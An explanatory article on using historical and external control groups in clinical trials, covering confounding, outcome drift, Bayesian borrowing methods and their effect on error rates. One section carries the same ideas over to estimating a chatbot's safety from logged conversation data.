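# Historical Controls in Clinical Trials as a Precedent for Judging AI Safety from Logged Data

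## Control groups, borrowed controls and logged AI data

A historical control is a comparison group of patients from before a clinical trial began, such as the control group of an earlier trial or patients in a disease registry. Investigators testing a new treatment use this group in place of some or all of the randomly assigned controls that a trial would normally have. Statisticians have argued since the 1970s about when this gives the right answer. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They can measure a new system's safety in a randomized comparison with the old one, or estimate it from records of past use.

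### What a control group is for

Patients recover or get worse for many reasons besides the drug they take. Some illnesses pass without treatment, and some patients report relief because they expect it. A control group shows what would have happened to the patients without the treatment, so researchers can separate the treatment's effects from those of other factors. The US Food and Drug Administration set out this purpose in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance it developed with European and Japanese regulators.

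*Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual notation of causal inference. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the patients in the trial. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. The control group's average outcome estimates the missing average of Y(0), and the estimate is correct only if the control patients fared, on average, as the treated patients would have without the treatment.

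Randomization secures this even for causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose 200 patients enter a trial and 40 of them carry an undiscovered gene variant that worsens their disease. A random draw sends 100 patients to each group. The variant has no influence on the draw, so each group receives 20 carriers on average, and usually between 17 and 23. The share of carriers in a group typically differs from 20% by about 3 percentage points in a trial this size, and by about 0.3 in a trial of 20,000 patients. The same holds for age, smoking and every other cause, whether or not anyone recorded it. Randomization does not guarantee balance in any single trial, as *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* points out, but the differences it leaves are due to chance, and an ordinary confidence interval allows for them. A registry offers no such assurance, because if it holds too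 many carriers, a registry ten times the size will have the same excess and only measure it more precisely.

Tumors rarely shrink without treatment, so shrinkage in a group of treated patients is good evidence that the treatment caused it, even without an untreated group for comparison. Most diseases are less predictable when untreated, so testing a treatment for them usually requires a control group.

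### Kinds of control group

A **concurrent control** is a comparison group randomized in the same trial and at the same time as the treatment group. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug has a concurrent control if it randomly assigns half its volunteers to an identical-looking placebo.

An **external control** is a group of patients from outside the trial, such as patients with the same cancer at a hospital that did not take part. If the outside patients come from an earlier time, they form a **historical control**. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) describes one that was part of the evidence for Anascorp, a scorpion antivenom. Investigators compared 1,526 people who received the antivenom in open-label studies with 97 earlier cases that they found in patient charts. The FDA's later draft guidance, *Considerations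 for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), also uses "concurrent" for outside patients observed during the same period as the trial. These patients are still external controls because nobody randomized them.

A **single-arm trial** gives every participant the new treatment and relies entirely on outside information for comparison. The sponsor of sebelipase alfa, a drug for a fatal enzyme deficiency in infants, tested it in a single-arm trial of nine babies and compared their outcomes with the records of earlier, untreated cases.

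A **hybrid trial** adds external controls to a randomized control group. Shoji, Yokota and Herrmann (2026) give an invented example in *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data*. A trial enrols 120 patients, assigns 80 to the treatment and 40 to the control, and then adds 40 historical patients to the control group, so that each group has 80. Using outside patients this way, at full or reduced weight, is called borrowing.

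A hybrid trial has two safeguards that a single-arm trial lacks. Zhu and colleagues point out that an analysis of the randomized patients alone gives a valid, if imprecise, benchmark, since that comparison stays sound whatever the borrowed patients are like, and that the randomized controls can expose a bias in the borrowed ones.

### Confounders, covariate shift and outcome drift

A **confounder** is a cause that affects both the outcome and who receives the treatment. Smokers die sooner, so smoking is a confounder if a lung-cancer trial has a smaller share of smokers than the registry that supplies its controls. An **unmeasured confounder** is one that the data don't record. For example, doctors may steer their frailest patients away from a demanding trial without recording frailty itself. FDA's 2023 draft describes a practical obstacle and a conceptual one. The practical obstacle is that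 data on a suspected confounder may be missing, or the two sources may measure it differently. The conceptual obstacle is that some important causes of the outcome may be unknown, so no one can match patients on them. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* raised the conceptual obstacle in 1978. It reports Schneiderman's remark that anyone who relies on past patients comes close to claiming complete knowledge of why some patients respond and others do not, and adds that investigators hardly ever have such knowledge.

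Zhu and colleagues divide the resulting bias into two parts. **Covariate shift** is a difference between the groups in recorded characteristics, which adjustment can remove. **Outcome drift** is the difference in control outcomes that remains after adjusting for everything recorded. They illustrate both with tumor size and survival; the numbers here are invented. Half the patients in a trial have small tumors and half have large ones. Without effective treatment, 80% of patients with small tumors and 40% of those with large tumors survive a year, or 60% overall. In the registry, only 20% of patients have small tumors, and one-year survival is lower for both sizes, at 70% and 30%, or 38% overall.

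If the trial patients receive a drug that does nothing and 60% of them survive, comparing them with the registry makes the drug seem to save 22 patients in every hundred. Reweighting the registry to the trial's mix of tumor sizes raises its survival to 50%, which removes 12 points of covariate shift. The other 10 points are outcome drift, but the analyst couldn't tell from the registry that they are not the effect of the drug. A hybrid trial with enough randomized controls would show this, because 60% of the controls would also survive.

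Drift has many sources besides unmeasured confounders. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) observe in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that supportive care improves over the years, so patients on an unchanged treatment live longer. Diagnosis also changes. Doctors once recognized many genetic disorders only when symptoms appeared, but genetic tests now find them earlier. Historical patients therefore have a shorter time from diagnosis to death than patients in a new trial, even if the new drug has no effect on survival. More sensitive scans can have a similar effect in cancer, because patients assigned to a given stage today are less ill than those assigned to it before. All these changes make the new treatment look better than it is. In its 2001 guidance, the FDA described it as well documented that untreated historical controls tend to do worse than apparently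 similar controls in randomized trials. It suggested that this may be because trial entry criteria usually select less sick patients.

### Error rates and non-inferiority

The **type I error rate** is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains the standard calculation. Investigators declare a treatment superior when the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage lies above zero, which happens by chance in 2.5% of trials of a treatment no better than its comparator. If 1,000 useless headache pills were tested this way, about 25 would pass. The 2.5% figure accounts only for chance and assumes that treatment is the only systematic difference between the two groups.

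**Power** is the chance of detecting an effect of a stated size when it exists. Suppose that 60% of heart patients survive a year on standard care and that 75% would survive on a new drug. A trial that splits 150 patients evenly has a power of about 51%, so it would miss this large benefit nearly half the time. If the sponsor assigns 100 patients to the drug and only 50 to the control, power falls to about 45%. Borrowing 50 external controls would raise it to about 63% without enrolling more patients, but this gain depends entirely on those controls being truly comparable to the trial's own.

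A **non-inferiority claim** is a claim that something new is not worse than the old by more than a set margin. For a new antibiotic, the margin might be 5 percentage points in the cure rate. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the claim succeeds because the interval excludes a loss of 5 points. An interval from 7 points worse to 5 points better has the same midpoint, but the claim fails. The claim can also concern harm. EMA describes non-inferior safety as showing that a treatment does not unacceptably raise the risk of an adverse reaction.

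Non-inferiority claims are open to an error that mostly does not affect superiority claims. If many patients in both groups forget their tablets, the groups' results become more alike, and a worse drug can pass as equal. Non-inferiority claims can also rely on historical data, even when the trial is randomized. Investigators who use a non-inferiority result to show that a drug works at all choose the margin from earlier trials of the old drug against placebo, so they assume that the old drug still works as well as it did then.

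### Why sponsors want external controls

The first reason a trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, turns to patients from outside the trial is that there are too few patients to randomize. A trial in a rare disease may take years to fill, and each patient assigned to the control group leaves one fewer on whom to test the drug. Childhood cancers, which Shoji and colleagues name alongside rare diseases, present a similar difficulty.

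Placebos are another obstacle. Parents of a dying child may refuse a trial in which random assignment could deny the child the only promising drug, and doctors may decline to ask them. A single-arm trial gives everyone the drug, so it is easier to recruit for. When an earlier trial already favors the new treatment, a randomized trial may still assign two or three patients to it for each control. Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* that this uneven split reduces statistical power, and they propose making up the loss with patients from electronic health records.

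Using historical controls can also save money and time, because the records of past patients already exist, whereas a new control group requires recruitment, long follow-up and running trial sites. Sometimes no trial has made the comparison that a later decision needs. Regulators licensed cetuximab for colorectal cancer on the basis of a trial that compared the drug alone with the drug plus chemotherapy, so it could not show how either compared with standard care. To estimate this for the agencies that pay for medicines, a research team searched patient notes at the trial's three largest centers and identified 66 patients who had received standard care outside the trial period.

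However, the ethical argument for external controls relies on the uncertain assumption that the promising drug benefits the patients who receive it. Many promising therapies had disappointing results or showed no efficacy in controlled trials, according to FDA's 2001 guidance.

### Pocock's conditions

Formal borrowing goes back to a 1976 paper by the British medical statistician Stuart Pocock. Many studies of the time had no randomized control group, which made it hard to say whether a new treatment had caused the results. Pocock proposed a middle course: keep some randomized controls, and combine them with control patients from an earlier trial, giving the earlier patients a weight that reflects how far one trusts them to represent the new ones. (The formulas belong with the statistical methods for borrowing.) Pocock also set six conditions for an acceptable historical control group, which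 Harton and colleagues reproduce. In paraphrase:

1. The historical patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, identical to that of the randomized controls.
2. They belonged to a recent clinical study with the same eligibility rules.
3. Both studies evaluated the treatment by the same methods.
4. Important patient characteristics have a comparable distribution in both groups.
5. The same organization ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
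6. Nothing else gives reason to expect different results in the two groups.

Only the comparison of patient characteristics relies on recorded data about individual patients. Most of the other conditions concern how the two studies were set up and run, and they protect indirectly against causes that no one recorded. A hospital that runs two trials in succession, with the same doctors and the same entry rules, is likely to draw similar patients and to care for them in similar ways, even in ways that no one records. The last condition is open-ended, and deciding whether it is met takes judgment rather than measurement.

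Hatswell and colleagues find that historical data only occasionally meet every condition on Pocock's list, and they would pool old and new controls without adjustment only where differences between the studies can virtually be ruled out. Health records also fall short because, as Harton and colleagues note, patients in routine care were not in a clinical study and were not treated by the same investigators. Outcomes can also be missing, as such records capture between 30% and 90% of deaths. Harton and colleagues still think these patients may serve as controls in a hybrid trial if their period, eligibility, treatment and outcome measurement closely match the trial's. This standard is considerably looser than Pocock's and relies more on statistical adjustment for the variables the records contain.

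### The same choice with logged data

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants to know whether its new version gives fewer harmful answers than the old one. Both versions ran last month. For every conversation, the company kept the user's messages, the version that replied, the reply, and a later verdict from a reviewer or an automatic classifier on whether the reply was harmful. Records like these, of what an AI system received, what it did and what followed, are called **logged data**. The old version handled 400,000 conversations and gave harmful answers in 1,200 of them, or 30 per 10,000. The new version handled 100,000 and gave harmful answers in 180, or 18 per 10,000.

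Whether the gap of 12 per 10,000 can be attributed to the new version depends on how conversations were assigned to it. The **logging policy** is the rule, known or unknown, that determined which system or action each logged case received. The company may have written the rule, for example by moving all business accounts to the new version first, or users may have picked a version from a menu for reasons the company never learned. If the company sent each conversation to the new version with a fixed probability of one in five, it knows the policy exactly, and the old version's conversations form a concurrent control.

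**Offline evaluation** means estimating how a system would behave from logged data, without deploying it in a new experiment. The crudest method subtracts one version's harm rate from the other's. A more careful analyst compares the rates within the same account type, language and topic. The company can also use replay, in which it runs the new version on the messages that users sent to the old one and scores the answers.

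The medical terms apply directly to this example. If business customers seldom ask for anything dangerous and the new version went mostly to them, the logs contain a covariate shift, which the company can adjust for because it knows the type of each account. It does not know users' intent, since a nurse and someone planning a poisoning may ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words. If users who try to extract harmful answers stayed with the old version because they had learned its weak points, intent is an unmeasured confounder, and the new version will look safer than it is. Outcome drift can arise when the old version's records come from an earlier month, before a new trick for evading its safeguards had spread. The company might also settle for a non-inferiority claim, such as that the new version gives at most 2 more harmful answers per 10,000 than the old.

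| Clinical trial | Logged AI data |
|---|---|
| External patients, such as those in an earlier trial or a registry | Old logs |
| Concurrent controls | Randomly split live traffic |
| Hybrid trial | Randomly split traffic enlarged with old logs |
| The choices of doctors and patients that decided who received which treatment | Logging policy |
| Unrecorded prognosis | Unrecorded user intent |
| Death or an adverse reaction | Harmful answer |

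## Statistical methods for borrowing past controls

An analyst first adjusts the external controls to resemble the trial's patients in every recorded characteristic, which removes covariate shift. Outcome drift may remain, so the analyst must then decide how much weight to give the external controls. Statisticians have proposed many rules for setting this weight, which differ mainly in how the weight changes when the external and concurrent controls disagree.

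### Alignment and propensity scores

Registries usually hold more patients than a trial, and more varied ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore start by applying the trial's entry criteria to the registry, keeping only patients who could have entered the trial. The analyst also checks that both sources define the treatment and the outcome in the same way. Follow-up must also start at the same point. If the trial counts survival from enrollment and the registry counts it from diagnosis, registry patients will seem to live longer than trial patients with the same course of disease.

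Eligible patients in the trial and the external source may still differ in their mix of characteristics. The standard tool for handling this is the **propensity score**, here the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics belongs to the trial rather than the external source. Analysts usually estimate it by logistic regression. *Improving operating characteristics of clinical trials by augmenting control arm* (Das, Salam and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that gives an external patient with propensity score e the weight e/(1 − e).

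In the earlier tumor example, suppose the trial has 50 patients with small tumors and 50 with large ones, and the registry has 100 with small tumors and 400 with large ones. Of the 150 patients with small tumors, 50 are in the trial, so e is 1/3 and each registry patient with a small tumor gets a weight of 0.5. For large tumors, e is 50/450, or 1/9, and the weight is 0.125. The registry patients in each group now count as 50 patients, which matches the trial's even mix. The rule can give a few unusual patients weights far above 1, so Das and colleagues cap every weight at 1.

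Analysts can also match each trial patient with external patients who have similar propensity scores and discard the unmatched ones, or fit a model that predicts the outcome from the recorded characteristics and average its predictions over the trial's patients. Doubly robust methods combine a propensity model with an outcome model and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Whichever method they use, analysts should adjust for causes of the outcome that doctors recorded before treatment began, because the treatment may have altered anything recorded later.

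All these methods rely on an assumption that Zhu and colleagues call conditional mean exchangeability:

E[Y(0) | trial, X] = E[Y(0) | external, X]

The assumption is that patients with the same recorded characteristics X would have the same average outcome without the treatment, whichever source they came from. Outcome drift violates this assumption, and weighting cannot correct for it. In the tumor example, the remaining 10-point gap exists within each tumor size, so reweighting by tumor size cannot close it.

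### Fixed discounts

An analyst who suspects drift can give the external patients less than full weight. Most methods for doing so are Bayesian. The analyst uses the external data to form a probability distribution for the control group's average outcome, called the prior, and then updates it with the trial's own data to get the posterior. Discounting the external data widens the prior, so it has less influence on the posterior.

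Pocock's 1976 method treats the drift as a random quantity that averages zero and has a variance v, which the analyst sets. Let s be the standard deviation of individual outcomes and n the number of external patients. The external average then carries as much information as

s² / (s²/n + v)

patients from the trial itself. If s is 1 and v is 0.01, which means a typical drift of 0.1, then 100 external patients count as 50. A registry of 10,000 counts as 99, and no registry could ever count as more than 100, because extra patients reduce the chance error in the external average but not the drift.

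The **power prior**, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, applies the discount to the likelihood, the function that measures how well each possible value θ of the control average fits the external data. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which uses the method to bring one cancer trial into the analysis of a later one, gives the formula:

p(θ | external data, a) ∝ L(θ | external data)ᵃ × p₀(θ)

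Here L is the likelihood, p₀ is the analyst's prior before seeing the external data, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The external patients count in full when a = 1 and not at all when a = 0.

In *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014) work through a case in which 65 of 100 historical patients responded to the control treatment. With a weight of a = 0.4 on the historical data, the analyst treats these patients as 26 responders among 40. If 140 of 200 concurrent controls then respond, the estimated response rate is 166 out of 240, or 69.2%. The concurrent controls alone would give 70%, and full pooling would give 68.3%.

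The figure of 40 patients is an **effective sample size**, the standard measure of how much an analysis has borrowed. It is the number of patients from the trial's own population who would supply the same information as the prior. For a power prior, it is a × n. Doctors can judge the claim "this analysis adds the equivalent of 40 control patients" more easily than a value of a or v.

The power prior with a fixed discount is **static borrowing**, because the analyst borrows 40 patients' worth of information however badly the two control groups disagree. If the concurrent response rate were 90%, the historical patients would still pull the estimate down to 86%. Zhu and colleagues report that treating a as unknown and estimating it from the data adapts poorly, because a comparison between two datasets contains very little information about a.

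### Test-then-pool

**Dynamic borrowing** gives external controls less weight the more their observed outcomes differ from those of the concurrent controls. In the simplest version, **test-then-pool**, the analyst tests whether the two control groups have the same average outcome. If the test finds no significant difference, the analyst pools all the controls at full weight. Otherwise, the analyst uses only the concurrent controls.

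Viele and colleagues apply this method to the same 100 historical patients and 200 concurrent controls, with a 10% significance level for the test. The analyst pools the two groups if between 109 and 149 of the concurrent controls respond. At 109 responders, the pooled estimate is 174 out of 300, or 58%. At 108, the analyst discards all 100 historical patients and the estimate falls to 54%. One patient's outcome therefore moves the estimate by four percentage points, and Viele and colleagues call such jumps "cliffs".

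A nonsignificant test is also weak evidence that the groups are alike. When the true response rate among the concurrent controls is 75%, ten points above the historical rate, the analyst in this example still pools about 40% of the time. A test at the 20% level rejects more easily, so the analyst pools less often but also discards good external data more often. Some statisticians instead use an equivalence test and pool only if the data show that any difference is small. Small trials seldom have enough data to show this.

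### Commensurate and meta-analytic-predictive priors

The **commensurate prior** avoids the jump by treating the two control averages as separate but related quantities. If φ is the true average in the external population and θ is the true average in the trial's, the prior is

θ | φ, η ~ Normal(φ, η)

The prior for θ is a normal distribution centered on the external average, and its variance η sets how far apart the two averages may be. A small η pulls the two estimates together, while a large η leaves the estimate from the trial's controls nearly unchanged. This is close to Pocock's formula, except that the analyst also puts a prior on η and updates it using the observed difference between the averages.

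The parameter η describes variation between studies, and a trial with one external source has only two studies. However many patients each contains, they give only one observed difference from which to estimate η, so the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior. Splitting a large registry into artificial substudies does not solve this. Zhu and colleagues warn that the pieces of one registry may resemble each other more than separate studies would, which would make the estimate of η too small.

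The **meta-analytic-predictive prior** is designed for several historical control groups. Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues set it out in 2010 in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*. It treats the control average in the new trial, θ, and those in the J earlier trials as draws from one common distribution:

θ, θ₁, …, θ_J ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The analyst fits this model to the earlier trials and uses its prediction for the next one as the prior for θ. For percentages, the model usually applies to the logarithm of the odds. Schmidli and Weber (2018) illustrate the approach with a trial of secukinumab, an antibody for a form of spinal arthritis. A conventional design would have compared 24 patients on the drug with 24 on placebo, but eight similar trials of other drugs had already measured how patients fare on placebo.

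Variation between trials, measured by the standard deviation τ of their true control averages, limits how much such a prior can contribute. Suppose that eight earlier trials each had 100 control patients, that individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and that τ is known to be 0.1. The predicted control average for a new trial then has a variance of 0.0125, so the 800 historical patients count as much as 80 control patients in the new trial. Even with a million patients in each earlier trial, they would count as only 89. In practice τ is also uncertain, which lowers the figure further.

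The method assumes that the new trial is **exchangeable** with the old ones, meaning that there is no reason in advance to expect its control average to be higher or lower than theirs. Steady improvement in supportive care would violate this assumption, because the newest trial would then be the most likely to have a control average above that of the earlier trials.

### The robust mixture prior

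A new trial may fall outside the range of the old ones. To allow for this, *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (2014) adds a second, nearly uninformative component to the prior:

p(θ) = w × p_inf(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

The informative component p_inf summarizes the external data, and the vague component p_vague allows almost any control average. The analyst sets w, the prior probability that the external data apply to the new trial. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the components as two competing models, one in which the analyst should borrow from the external data and one in which the analyst should ignore them completely.

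When the concurrent controls' results arrive, Bayes' theorem updates the weight. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, write the new weight as

w̃ = w × m_inf / (w × m_inf + (1 − w) × m_vague)

where m_inf and m_vague are the probability densities that each component had assigned to the result that occurred. The component that predicted the result better gains weight.

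In a hypothetical example, a trial has 100 concurrent and 100 external controls, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The prior's informative component has a variance of 0.01, the variance of the average outcome of 100 patients. Its vague component has a variance of 1, the same as for a single patient's outcome. Both components are centered on the external average, which is set to zero, and each has a prior weight of one half.

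The average of the concurrent controls has a sampling variance of 0.01 of its own. The informative component therefore predicts it with a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the vague component with a variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. If the concurrent average differs from the external one by d, the odds in favor of the informative component are

√(1.01/0.02) × exp(−d²/0.04 + d²/2.02)

When d is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the odds are 7.1 to 1 in favor of the informative component, which gives it a weight of 88%. It gains weight because it concentrated its probability near the observed value, while the vague component spread its probability over many values that did not occur. The odds fall to 2.7 to 1 when d is 0.2 and to about 1 to 64 when d is 0.5.

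| Difference between control averages | Weight on the informative component | Estimated control average | Precision of the estimate, in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.13 | 121 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.23 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.49 | 93 |

The last column gives the number of patients whose simple average would be as precise as the estimate. Without borrowing, that number would be 100. If the control groups agree exactly, borrowing adds the equivalent of 78 patients, fewer than the 100 past patients available, because some doubt remains about whether their results apply to the current trial.

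The method almost stops borrowing when the external and concurrent controls differ greatly. At a difference of 0.5, its estimate is almost the same as the concurrent average. At a moderate difference of 0.2, the external controls retain most of the weight and pull the estimate from 0.20 to 0.13. If that difference reflects real drift, the estimated treatment effect is wrong by 0.07. The next section covers how such errors affect false positive rates. The method cannot avoid this error, because chance alone often produces a difference of 0.2 between two groups of 100. At a difference of 0.3, the data do not clearly favor either component, and the estimate is less precise than it would be without borrowing.

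Effective sample size is harder to define for a mixture prior than for a power prior because the mixture's effective sample size changes with the trial's result. Jiang, Nie and Yuan (2020), in *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials*, note that competing formulas often give substantially different answers, which sometimes exceed the number of patients in the external source. Reporting a range over possible results, as in the table, is therefore more informative than reporting a single number.

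The results also depend on the variance of the vague component. In the example, raising it from 1 to 10,000 raises the posterior weight on the informative component at a difference of 0.5 from 1.5% to 58%. The very vague component spreads its probability so thinly that the informative component gets more weight even when it predicts the data poorly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Many analysts avoid it by giving the vague component the information of a single patient, as in the example. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that a large variance is safe if the analyst chooses the prior weight w to suit it. In the example, a variance of 10,000 with a prior weight of about 1% on the informative component gives nearly the same results as a variance of 1 with a prior weight of one half.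 Analysts therefore cannot read the prior weight on its own as a degree of trust in the external data.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the mixture prior is not dynamic, because the analyst fixes the whole prior in advance and Bayes' theorem then uses all of it. They prefer the self-adapting mixture prior, a variant that sets the mixture weight w from the observed agreement between the control groups. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "dynamic". The prior is fixed, but the posterior weight on the external data falls as the control groups diverge, which is what most authors mean by dynamic borrowing.

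### Elastic priors

The **elastic prior** of Jiang and colleagues lets the analyst decide directly how much disagreement is too much. The analyst first measures disagreement with a statistic T, such as the difference between the two control averages divided by its standard error. An elastic function g(T) then converts T into a discount between 0 and 1, and the prior for the control average is

θ ~ Normal(external average, s² / (n × g(T)))

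When the groups agree, g(T) is close to 1 and the external patients count in full. As T grows, g(T) falls toward 0 and the prior becomes so wide that it has no influence. The effective sample size is n × g(T).

To choose the function g, the analyst asks clinicians how large a difference between the control groups would make borrowing inappropriate. The analyst then simulates many concurrent control groups with no drift, and many more with a drift of that size in either direction, and sets g close to 1 for values of T typical without drift and close to 0 for values typical with it. Jiang and colleagues found that a simple step function, which allows full borrowing when T is below a threshold and none when it is above, performed about as well as a smooth curve.

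Suppose that in the trial from the mixture example, the analyst chooses a smooth curve that falls from 0.99 at T = 1 to 0.01 at T = 2.5. If the difference is 0.2, then T = 1.4 and the analysis borrows 75 of the 100 external patients. If the difference is 0.5, then T = 3.5 and it borrows none. The mixture prior behaves in much the same way, because both methods rely on the same noisy comparison. The elastic prior makes the cutoff explicit and ties it to a medical judgment, but it uses the concurrent controls twice, once to set the prior and once to update it, and the analyst has to defend the shape of the curve.

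Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough patients in both groups, their method borrows fully when there is no drift and not at all when there is any. Commensurate and meta-analytic-predictive priors lack this property unless the number of historical studies also grows. The result applies to very large samples, but sponsors borrow controls mainly when samples are small.

### Selecting individual patients

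The methods described so far discount all patients in an external source equally for drift. But a registry might contain some patients who resemble the trial's controls and others who don't, for example because only some of its hospitals provide modern supportive care. Recent methods try to keep the comparable patients and drop the rest.

Gao and colleagues published one such method in 2025, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls*, describe in detail. The analyst fits one model that predicts outcomes for the concurrent controls and another for the external ones. For each external patient j, the difference between the two predictions is an estimated bias b̂ⱼ. These estimates are noisy and almost never exactly zero, so the analyst replaces them with the values bⱼ that minimize

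(b̂ − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b̂ − b) + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ| / |b̂ⱼ|^ν

The first term keeps the new bias values close to the original estimates, and its matrix Σ describes the uncertainty of those estimates. The second term penalizes every nonzero bias. The penalty is heaviest where the original estimate was small, which pushes those biases to exactly zero. The tuning constants λ and ν set the strength of the penalty. The analyst then borrows the patients whose new bias value is zero.

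Yang and colleagues object that this approach compares averages for patients of a given type, so it can still include an individual with a very atypical outcome. They instead measure how much the outcome model for the concurrent controls would change if one external patient were added. A large change suggests that the patient is not comparable. They rank the external patients by this influence score, add them in groups starting with the least influential, and choose the group size with the smallest estimated error from bias and chance combined. If nearly all the external patients look incomparable, the method can first estimate their bias and subtract it from their outcomes. They also see uses outside medicine, such as adding old user logs to a small randomized test on a digital marketing platform.

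These methods don't assume that every external patient is exchangeable with the trial's controls, but they need other assumptions. Gao's method assumes that some external patients have no bias and that the analyst can identify them, which takes a moderate or large number of concurrent controls. Both approaches depend on the outcome model for those controls. They also judge comparability by outcomes, so they can miss a patient whose unrecorded prognosis is different but whose outcome is unremarkable by luck. Because the analyst uses outcomes to choose the patients, a confidence interval that ignores this selection will be too narrow.

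**Prognostic adjustment** is a more cautious method that uses the external patients only to train a model to predict outcomes from recorded characteristics. The analysis of the randomized trial then adjusts for each trial patient's predicted outcome as one more characteristic. If the external patients are misleading, the predictions are poor and the adjustment achieves little, but the drift does not bias the comparison, which is still between randomized groups. The drawback is a smaller gain in precision. Zhu and colleagues note that in large samples the method does no better than the best adjustment based on the trial's data alone.

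### The need for concurrent controls

Every dynamic method compares the external controls with concurrent ones and can respond only to differences that this comparison detects. Trials with few concurrent controls have the greatest need to borrow, but they are also the least able to detect when they shouldn't. If the trial in the mixture example had 20 concurrent controls instead of 100, a difference of 0.5 would leave the informative component with a weight of 37% instead of 1.5%. The estimated control average would be 0.33, although the concurrent controls averaged 0.50.

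A single-arm trial has no concurrent controls to compare with the past ones. The test in test-then-pool therefore cannot be run, the elastic prior's congruence measure T cannot be calculated, and the weight in a mixture prior stays where the analyst set it. The treated patients cannot replace the missing controls, because their outcomes combine any drift since the past trials with the effect of the drug.

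Many single-arm trials go further and treat the historical result as exact. In an example from Viele and colleagues, a sponsor gives the new drug to 200 patients and tests whether their response rate exceeds the historical 65%. The trial succeeds if at least 144 respond, regardless of how similar patients would have done on the old treatment. Viele and colleagues point out that this amounts to borrowing an infinite number of controls, since even full pooling would allow for the chance error in a historical group of 100.

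Discounting the external data in a single-arm trial would widen the confidence interval, but the analyst would need information from outside the trial to decide how much to discount. Zhu and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis in which the analyst subtracts a range of assumed biases from the estimated effect and finds the smallest one that would overturn the conclusion. Clinicians then have to judge whether a bias of that size is plausible.

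## What hidden bias does to error rates

Hidden bias in external controls can raise the type I error rate far above its nominal 2.5%. The increase depends on the size of the bias, the amount of external data and the borrowing method.

### A worked example

A hypothetical trial assigns 100 patients to a new drug and 100 to a control group, and the analyst also has 100 external controls from a registry. The outcome is a health score with a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores are better. The drug has no effect. The registry patients score 0.2 lower on average than the trial's own controls for a reason nobody recorded, such as frailty. This shift is small enough that a randomly chosen registry patient would score higher than a randomly chosen trial control 44% of the time.

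The analyst uses a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. Without borrowing, the difference between the drug and control averages has a standard error of 0.141, so the analyst declares an effect if the drug group leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.28. If the drug has no effect, this happens in 2.5% of such trials.

With full pooling, registry patients make up half of the control group and lower its average by 0.1, so the drug seems to add 0.1 to a patient's score. Pooling also reduces the standard error to 0.122, which lowers the bar for success to 0.24. If Z is a standard normal variable, the type I error rate is

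P(Z > 1.96 − 0.1/0.122) = P(Z > 1.14) = 12.6%

Test-then-pool offers only modest protection. The two control groups differ by 0.2 on average, with a standard error of 0.141. A two-sided 5% compatibility test rejects only if the difference is at least 0.28, so about 71% of the time it misses the shift and the analyst pools. The overall type I error rate is about 9%, and nearly all these errors come from trials where the analyst pooled. This is because the compatibility test tends to reject when the concurrent controls have done unusually well by luck, and a useless drug rarely beats such a group.

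More external data raises the type I error rate further. With 1,000 registry patients, the pooled control group consists almost entirely of registry patients, and its average is 0.18 too low. The standard error falls to 0.104, so the analyst is more confident in the wrong answer. The type I error rate is about 41%, and it would be about 52% with an unlimited registry.

| Shift in the external controls | Full pooling, 100 external | Full pooling, 1,000 external | Test-then-pool, 100 external |
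|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 worse | 6.0% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 worse | 12.6% | 41.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 worse | 23.1% | 74.3% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 worse | 53.2% | 99.2% | 4.8% |

The error rate of full pooling can approach 100% if the shift is large enough. The error rate of test-then-pool peaks at just over 10%, when the shift is about 0.3, and then falls as the compatibility test starts to detect the shift. Moderate shifts are therefore the most harmful for a dynamic method. The error rate of test-then-pool also slightly exceeds 2.5% when there is no shift, because the analyst uses the concurrent controls twice, first to decide whether to pool and then to judge the drug.

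### The gain in power and its price

If the drug does raise the average score by 0.4, the trial alone has 81% power. Pooling 100 unbiased external controls raises this to 90%. A trial without external data would need about 133 patients in each group to reach the same power.

An analyst who fears a shift of 0.2 could make the pooled test stricter by raising its threshold from 0.24 to 0.34. This holds the type I error rate at 2.5% even if the registry patients are 0.2 worse. But if they are unbiased, the stricter test has only 69% power, which is less than the trial would have had without the external data.

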